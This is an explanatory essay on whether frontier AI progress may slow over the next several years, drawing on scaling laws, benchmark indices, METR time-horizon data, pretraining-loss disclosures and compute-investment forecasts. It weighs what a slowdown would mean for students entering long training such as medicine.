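# Whether AI progress will slow for several years, and what a slowdown would do to the value of a long education

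## What a slowdown would be, and who has a stake in it

A student who decides in December 2026 to enter an American medical school the following autumn and hopes to become a specialist faces about ten years of training. Medical school takes four years, and residency, which is supervised work in a hospital, and further specialisation might take six more. The student would qualify in 2037, aged perhaps 33, and could practise until about 2070. Whether the choice turns out well depends a good deal on what AI can do in the 2030s and 2040s.

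In AAMCNews' *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, an interview for the news service of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, described a medical student as betting on what a physician's life will be like 30 years from now. Some students decline that bet, including Aditya Jain, a Harvard medical student who chose to found a company instead of applying to residency. In Op-Med's *Why I Didn't Apply to Residency … and What I'm Doing Instead*, Jain projected the recent growth of AI capability forward and asked what medical expertise would be worth at the end of residency in 2030, let alone at retirement in 2080.

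That reasoning relies on the growth continuing. If AI progress slowed for several years, a long education would look safer, though how much safer would depend on what slowed, when, and for how long.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A slowdown is a period of at least two years in which the capability of frontier models improves clearly more slowly than it has recently. A plateau is an extreme slowdown, in which capability barely improves.

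### How frontier models improve

Developers make a frontier model in stages, starting with pretraining, which gives the model broad knowledge. The model processes very large amounts of text, images and other data and learns to predict them. After a wrong prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions a little better. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

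In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The software may judge answers by what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, by automatically checking whether they are right. Developers have also taught models to work through a problem in written steps before answering. This takes more computation each time the model is used, but it has brought large gains on hard problems.

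Improvement has three sources: more compute, better algorithms, and better data and tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of compute in the largest model-training runs at about fivefold a year. Better algorithms give the same capability for less compute. Estimates of their pace of improvement run from twofold to sixfold a year, a range that shows how poorly it can be measured. Better data and tasks include more and cleaner material for pretraining and, for reinforcement learning, more problems with answers that a machine can check. Mathematics and software have many such problems, while bedside medicine probably has fewer. The experts leave open how far recent gains will carry over to fields where data are scarce and good performance is hard to judge.

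Researchers describe the return on compute with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many model-training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the basic form, which for compute comes to this:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts data it has not seen. C is compute, L∞ is the lowest loss that more compute can approach, A is a constant, and α sets how fast loss falls as compute grows.

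Loss falls slowly as compute grows because α is small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a version of the formula without the floor and found an α of about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. A further 11% fall takes a hundred times the original compute, and halving the loss takes about a million times.

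Equal gains, in other words, require multiplying the inputs, so progress can slow even if compute keeps growing. While compute grows fivefold every year, an α of 0.05 implies that loss falls by about 8% a year. If compute only doubled every year, loss would fall by about 3% a year, and progress from this source would have slowed by more than half.

The formula summarises past results, and nobody has shown that it must hold at larger scales. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) stress that scaling laws do not guarantee that further scaling will bring useful improvements. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve, but they noted that it must flatten somewhere before loss reaches zero. Loss is also a poor guide to skill, because particular abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance improves smoothly,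 and reinforcement learning adds gains that a formula for pretraining leaves out. A small α is therefore not proof that AI is about to slow. Progress was rapid for years with the same small α because developers kept multiplying the compute.

### What could cause a slowdown

Measured progress was accelerating in late 2026, so a slowdown would need a cause. Developers might run short of an input such as chips, electricity, data or money. Each further unit of research effort might add less capability than the last. Or companies and governments might limit development deliberately.

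These would not last equally long. A shortage of electricity ends when enough power stations open, and a legislature can lift a limit it has set. It is harder to predict when diminishing returns would end, since a new method may end them at any time. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, raises the possibility that slow progress up to 2030 could be followed by a breakthrough that catches institutions unprepared. That kind of slowdown would be uncomfortable for someone who qualifies in 2037, because AI would change slowly while they studied and abruptly afterwards.

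There is not much evidence that diminishing returns have already set in. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article about people who doubt the present approach, concedes that little hard evidence points to scaling failing soon. Still, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds that developers will not reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Both could be right without AI progress slowing in a way that would help a student. An AI that falls short of a human mind in some respects may still do most of a specialist's paid work, and research on very large computers is also a way of making progress.

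### Four things people call slowing

An AI "slowdown" can mean that capability plateaus, that it grows more slowly, that companies take longer to release models they already have, or that workplaces are slow to adopt them. Only the first two are slowdowns in AI progress itself, because frontier capability can keep rising while a company withholds a model or hospitals are slow to buy one. Each of the four would affect a medical student who qualifies in 2037 differently.

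One kind of slowdown is a plateau. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers passenger aircraft as a historical parallel: their speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots. Airlines still changed a great deal after 1960, and the use of AI would keep changing too. In the scenario that Hobbs and colleagues call "Progress Stalls", the best systems stop improving, but their use keeps spreading and developers keep building applications on them. If capability froze in 2028, hospitals would have spent nine years learning to use AI models much like those of 2028 by the time the student qualified.

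How capable AI is when progress stops matters too. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 handles tasks that take a person hours. By February 2026, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, frontier models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50%. If progress stalled at the end of 2026, the student would face more capable AI than in that scenario.

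A slowdown would delay the date when AI reaches a given level of ability. Suppose that, from the start of 2027, AI needs five more years of progress at the recent rate before it can do most of a specialist's diagnostic work. At the recent rate it gets there at the start of 2032. At half that rate it gets there in 2037, just as the student qualifies. If progress instead runs at half speed for only four years and then recovers, those four years bring two years' worth of improvement, the other three years' worth take three more years, and AI gets there at the start of 2034. That is a delay of two years. Progress would have to stop completely for those four years to cause a four-year delay.

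An outsider can easily mistake slow release for slow progress. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced one underlying model in two forms. According to its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, only vetted partners who defend critical software could use Mythos 5, while the general public got Fable 5, which had additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Where those safeguards took effect, Fable 5 scored about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8. A student who tested the public version in those areas would have underestimated the state of the art. If developers held back whole models for years, the student might be reassured by seeing little progress during medical school, then see several years of it arrive at once during residency.

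Slow adoption can also protect a job, even when an AI that could do much of the work is on sale. Software developers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medicine moves more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a system that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. In the example above, hospitals would be using the AI of 2032 widely sometime between 2035 and 2037, still no later than the year the student qualifies. The two-year delay from a slowdown would add to the adoption delay and move that range to between 2037 and 2039.

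Adoption can also exceed expectations when capability falls short of them. The Government Office for Science treats capability, access, adoption and the displacement of workers as separate uncertainties, and in two of its five scenarios AI progress slows after 2028. Both end in 2030 at the same low point on its capability scale, which still represents AI substantially more capable than the systems of mid-2026. In "Slow Burn", legal, social and safety constraints limit the use of AI, and sectors such as health lose few jobs. In "Open Frontier", cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, and many more workers lose their jobs. The scenarios are planning aids with no probabilities attached, so a student can't use them to predict which outcome to expect. But they suggest that a slowdown in AI progress wouldn't by itself make a profession safe.

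### How long professional training lasts

People have the most at stake if their professional training, whether a degree, a residency, a doctorate or an apprenticeship, lasts long enough for AI to change greatly before they finish. In the United States, a bachelor's degree usually takes four years, and future lawyers add three years of law school, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers*. Doctorates vary more in length. For people who finished in 2024, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, or 8.6 years from the bachelor's degree. The median from the start of the programme was 5.3 years in engineering and 6.8 in the humanities and arts.

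Medicine takes the longest. AAMC's *The Road to Becoming a Doctor* puts the whole course at seven to 15 years: four years of medical school for most students, three to seven of residency, and for some a fellowship of one to three years in a narrower specialty. Students hesitated over the length of training before AI became a concern. Scientific American's *Making the Case for Medical School*, a mid-2010s essay by a Stanford student, puts it at no less than 11 years after high school and as many as 17 or more. The essay considers that time alongside debt, 80-hour weeks and the salaries on offer in finance and technology, but does not mention AI.

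| Path | Usual length | Finish, if begun in autumn 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, after a bachelor's degree | 3 years | 2030 |
| Bachelor's degree | 4 years | 2031 |
| Doctorate, from the start of the programme | 5.7 years (median) | 2033 |
| Bachelor's degree and law school | 7 years | 2034 |
| Medical school, residency and any fellowship | 7 to 15 years | 2034 to 2042 |

The return on a long education comes almost entirely after qualification, in the decades of higher earnings that repay the years of study. A four-year slowdown therefore does not protect the value of a bachelor's degree just because it lasts as long as the degree. A slowdown from 2027 to 2030 would end before the medical student had begun residency, and so before there was any specialist's income to protect. The student would benefit afterwards only because AI would be less advanced than it would have been without the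 slowdown.

The value of a two-year delay then depends on when AI would otherwise have taken over most of the work. If that date was 2032, it moves to 2034, which is still three years before the student qualifies, so the student gains nothing. If it was 2039, the student gets four good years instead of two, which is still few for ten years of preparation. If it was 2060, the student gets 25 good years instead of 23, and medicine would have been a sound choice with or without the slowdown.

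## What measurements of AI systems show up to December 2026

Whether AI takes over most of a specialist's work in 2032, 2039 or 2060 depends partly on how fast it is improving now. AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to build one out of test results. The main measures at the end of 2026 are a combined benchmark score, the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and pretraining loss. All three show progress speeding up at some point since 2024, though the date differs between them.

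### Putting a number on capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a way of scoring the answers. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones solve nearly everything. The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study from April, the organisation's researchers give the formula they used for a similar index of mathematics:

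P = σ(a · (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, an ability one unit above the difficulty gives a 73% chance, and two units give 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models with no test in common can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models link their tests. On the resulting scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

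Nobody can show that the step from 130 to 140 on the index is as large as the step from 140 to 150, so if the index starts to rise twice as fast, AI isn't necessarily becoming useful twice as fast. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and the index then overestimates their models.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR hired programmers, timed them on tasks of many lengths, and gave models the same tasks. In one task, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, people took about eight hours to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Models succeed more often on short tasks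 than on long ones. The 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about three hours for GPT-5. That is roughly 12 doublings in six and a half years, or one every six months.

A model with a three-hour horizon fails half its attempts at tasks that take a person three hours, though it may finish in minutes. The horizon therefore doesn't show that the model can stand in for a person for three hours, and an employer who needed 99% reliability would find the useful horizon much shorter.

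### The acceleration of 2024

The Epoch researchers compared eight curves by how well each predicted scores they had held back. A close fit to past scores proves little, because a flexible enough curve will fit any set of them. The simplest curve was a straight line, which means progress at a constant rate. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work in written steps, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five all curved upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

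For ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of later models. They then added the next model to the fitted set and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window testing. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off. They also varied which models counted, because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster, and their conclusions held for each selection.

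They applied the test to ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had clearly accelerated on the first three. The pair of lines did best across those three metrics, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

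Several of the upward curves predicted about as well as the pair of lines. The data could therefore show that progress had become faster, but not whether it had settled at a new constant rate or was still speeding up. These two possibilities lead to similar forecasts over six months, but very different ones over the ten years of a specialist's training.

The date of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that ECI began growing 90% faster in April 2024 and that time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model was released. In that period developers were expanding reinforcement learning, using more computation for each answer and teaching models to write out their reasoning, and a trend line can't separate the effects of these changes.

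Results on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on these conditions. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

A bigger reason for caution is that the three accelerating metrics draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest. A doctor who changes a patient's medication, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether the choice was right, and may never learn whether another drug would have worked better. The Epoch researchers warn that progress on tasks like this may not have sped up as much. ECI and time horizon also overlap in what they test, so their agreement is weaker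 evidence than agreement between independent measures. None of the four metrics provides a long record of AI's progress at clinical judgement, which is what a medical student would most like to see.

### Flat loss, rising capability

Pretraining loss can be measured without exam questions, and a developer can use the same test for years while still leaving models room to improve. Companies rarely published it before November 2026. That month OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using such figures to set limits on development.

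The figures are log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example of a sentence about liking chocolate. The tester gives the model every word but the last and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

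OpenAI measures its models' loss, which is lower when they predict the next token better, on a fixed sample of its own code that they have not seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. These losses correspond to average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token (geometric averages). The increases look small compared with the differences in what the models could do. The later model began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI researchers had been giving its predecessors for more than a year. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

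Pretraining loss fell very unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, three METR researchers, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The early decline came largely from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

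Anyone who had tracked only this number from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had reached a plateau. But its models improved a great deal in those years. The clearest figures came from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was also the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set loss beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives the numbers for four OpenAI models:

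| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002, and the average probability of the correct token rose from 40.5% to 40.6%. Over the same 11 months, AECI rose by 22 points. At the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for non-reasoning models, that rise would have taken more than three and a half years. Epoch's index and Anthropic's are not identical, but they give o1 almost the same score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet followed the same pattern, with nearly equal loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

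Better pretraining still improved scores in those years. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3 gained more than that from reinforcement learning, on a base model no better than GPT-4o's.

One source of progress nearly stalled for almost three years without causing a slowdown. This weakens any forecast of a plateau in AI that relies on a single input, such as a shortage of text for pretraining. For AI to plateau, developers would have to run out of gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra computation per answer at about the same time.

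The episode also gives some reason to expect slower progress later. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could increase that amount many times over by moving chips from other work. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's compute, the amount it uses can grow only about as fast as the total. Part of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 may therefore have been a one-off gain. Pretraining at OpenAI picked up again in 2026, but there is no guarantee that another source of progress will pick up the next time one slows.

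People disagree about how far to trust that 2026 drop. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but concedes it is possible, because the sample of held-out code is small. Another worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an equally good model gets a worse score. An uncorrected change would hide progress around 2024 and make the curve look too flat there. It wouldn't produce a steep fall in 2026 among models that share a tokenizer.

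The loss also depends on the test text. A developer who put more code into pretraining would lower the loss on a sample of code, without necessarily making the model better at predicting a medical journal. Raschka would like to see the curve drawn against compute instead of dates, which would be far more useful for forecasting a slowdown. If loss fell because OpenAI multiplied its compute, it can keep falling only as long as compute keeps growing. A shortage of chips would matter less if the fall came from better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's help with research, but doesn't say how much came from each.

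Other companies' results offer a partial check. Microsoft ran one of its own base models on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's curve, from Claude 1 to unreleased models, also falls over time. But Anthropic measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains.

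In future, too, a flat loss curve would be poor evidence of a slowdown. The curve has to flatten as loss nears its floor, the L∞ of the scaling law, and nobody knows where that floor is for OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss near the floor to bring larger gains in ability than the same improvements bring now.

### Progress inside Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the models that companies release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. They published their assessment on 5 November. Three of the unreleased models had finished their main computation only between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

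METR found that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of that earlier period came after the breaks that Epoch found in 2024, so this looks like a second acceleration.

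The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had itself reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With public models alone, a sceptic could still argue for one large jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged rate, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

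METR was confident that faster growth of compute for model training did not cause the acceleration. Compute was presumably still contributing to progress, but it was growing no faster than before. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called this figure very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If the figure is right, that use of AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9. That would cut its present pace by more than a third. Progress could therefore slow even with plenty of chips and data, for example if AI stopped being useful for the remaining research problems.

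METR saw no significant bottleneck to progress over the following 12 months in algorithms, data, or compute for model training and experiments. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in. The forecast also covers only 12 months, which is short compared with ten years of study.

The assessment covers only one company, and other developers may have gained more or less from AI. AECI, like the metrics in Epoch's study, measures tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. The rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it is.

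Outsiders can't check the explanation either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. Its judgment therefore deserves some weight, but readers still have to take the 80% largely on trust. The evidence for the acceleration itself is stronger, because even the low end of the confidence interval is a 50% rise.

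Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures in informal polls. Those using the best internal model in October estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company in proportion. An engineer who writes code 12 times as quickly still has to wait for experiments to run.

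Experience with such estimates supports METR's caution. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced software developers did some of their usual tasks with AI and some without. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, the developers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The models they used are now long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps in late 2026, but it does show that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work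 four hours for each hour that passed. Redwood's analyst thought this very unlikely.

### Tasks that take a person a week

METR's own benchmark has had trouble keeping up with AI models. On 20 November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated its time-horizon estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In February the horizon was about 12 hours. Growing from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at that pace.

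A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so a task set that is hard enough one November needs tasks ten times as long by the next. METR could pay programmers to spend eight hours on a problem, but paying several of them to spend weeks on each of many problems would be much more expensive, and for the longest new tasks METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need. The fewer tasks at the top of the range, the more the result depends on a handful of successes and failures.

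Estimates of past progress also change when the test changes. In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the benchmark, the one that Epoch used, with new tasks and new software for running the models. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier models, partly because some older ones were no longer available or did not work with the new software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which is reassuring about the broad trend, but those margins are wide, so the estimated horizon of any one model could be well off.

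The new tests included work that calls for judgement. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. These results cover only two kinds of task at one date, so they show a gap but not whether it is closing.

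Some critics think even the software results are misleading. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real projects are messier than benchmark tasks, and the horizons on them are much shorter. At 80% reliability, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Still, the figures from real projects are probably more relevant to a future physician than the benchmark, because a patient's problem seldom arrives with complete instructions and an automatic check on the answer.

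### Reading the trends five years ahead

None of these measures shows any sign that a slowdown had begun by December 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about 2031. Epoch tested its curves at most 12 months ahead. Nobody has tested any of these trends as a five-year forecast of reasoning models, which had existed for little more than two years.

If a time horizon of 40 hours kept doubling every 3.6 months for five years, it would reach about four million hours, or some 2,000 years of one person's work. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the figure has no clear meaning. If the horizon doubled at half that rate, every 7.2 months, it would reach a little over six working years. At a quarter of the rate it would reach about 18 working weeks, which would still be a large advance on late 2026, at least for well-specified software tasks.

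Projections from ECI are similar. Five years at 14 points a year would add 70 points, and five years at the older rate of 6 would add 30. GPT-5 scored 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A return to the frontier's 2023 pace would easily count as a slowdown, but AI would still change a great deal before a medical student finished residency. AI would stay roughly as it is over that period only if progress came much closer to a plateau.

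Past trends have also often failed to continue. OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell seven times as fast as before. A forecast in 2025 that the loss would stay nearly flat would have been wrong within months, and the steep decline may not continue after 2026 either.

If a slowdown comes, most people will learn of it late. Companies finish models months before releasing them, and the Epoch researchers wanted at least four or five data points before fitting a curve. A slowdown that began in early 2028 might not stand out from ordinary gaps between releases until well into 2029. By then, a student who entered medical school in autumn 2027 would have completed about two of the four years.

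## Whether computing power, data and money will run short

A student choosing now can't wait for measurements to reveal a slowdown, so it is more useful to look at the possible causes. Compute for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year because developers have bought more chips, bought better ones and kept them running for longer. They can't keep increasing any of these at the same rate forever. Most estimates of when the limits will start to matter fall between 2027 and 2031, when someone who enters medical school in autumn 2027 would still be there.

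### The wait for bigger clusters

A company that needs a few million dollars' worth of chips can rent them almost at once. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre to hold more of them takes one to two years, and building a very large data centre or a power station for it takes two to three years. A project of around $300 billion would require the chip industry to build new factories, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait between planning an AI project and putting the result to use.

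Longer lead times slow growth because investors want to see results before investing more. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousand times more compute would bring in, so investors prefer to pay for perhaps ten times more, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next step. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects one around 2035, because the extra waits add up over successive rounds of investment.

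This estimate covers all of a company's compute. Epoch AI thought that the compute used in a single training run could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave it a larger share of their chips, which would leave fewer for experiments and customers.

Epoch AI concedes that each tenfold step might add as little as four months, and that some builders are much faster than average. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors may also fund the next round of spending before they see what the last one earned, contrary to what the argument assumes. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from about $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times.

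### How long a run can last

Developers have made their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Chips and methods improve during a run, so if it lasts too long, a competitor who starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI treats one year as the practical limit.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates when training runs will reach their maximum length by comparing two trends. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year. If developers had run the same hardware for a full year each time, it would have grown 3.2-fold a year. The two trends meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. The exact month means little, because Epoch AI also gives a much wider interval, 2026 to 2036, and knew the training time of only 19 of its 42 models.

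After the lines meet, compute would grow 3.2-fold a year unless developers added chips faster. A tenfold increase would then take two years instead of 18 months, a fairly mild slowdown. The limit on run length could also move. Under Epoch AI's most aggressive assumptions about technical progress and investment, no run should last more than six months. If developers accepted runs of three years, the lines would not meet until 2031. If chips and methods were improving slowly, developers would have more reason to accept long runs, and the limit would loosen.

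### When spending stops growing

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has argued that the slowdown will be much sharper. The largest clusters have become about 3.5 times as powerful each year. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and the rest comes from higher spending. On that trend, a leading cluster would cost about $25 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable by then.

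If spending levelled off, only the factor of 1.4 would remain. A tenfold increase in compute would take nearly seven years instead of under two, so growth would fall to about a quarter of its previous pace. If spending still rose by 10% a year, a tenfold increase would take a little over five years, and growth would fall to about a third. With level spending, developers would need until about 2050 to repeat the increase they achieve between 2022 and 2028.

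Nesov's later estimates are milder. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) expects a leading company's own computing capacity, measured by the power it draws, to grow from 3 or 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 10 a year later and 40 at the end of 2030. The compute for pretraining the largest model is expected to grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 (nearly fourfold a year), then 11-fold from 2028 to 2031 (about 2.2-fold a year, or three-fifths of the earlier pace). These estimates differ from the older argument mostly in that funding continues.

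Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more optimistic still. It concludes that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can continue to 2030 and probably will. The largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025, on clusters that cost about $200 billion. A frontier training run used only about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips while it lasted, so training runs could grow faster than the supply of chips for some years.

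This forecast also depends on money. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. It expects the investment to pay off partly because AI companies' revenues had been tripling every year and, at that rate, would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Epoch AI and Nesov therefore disagree largely about how much AI companies will earn.

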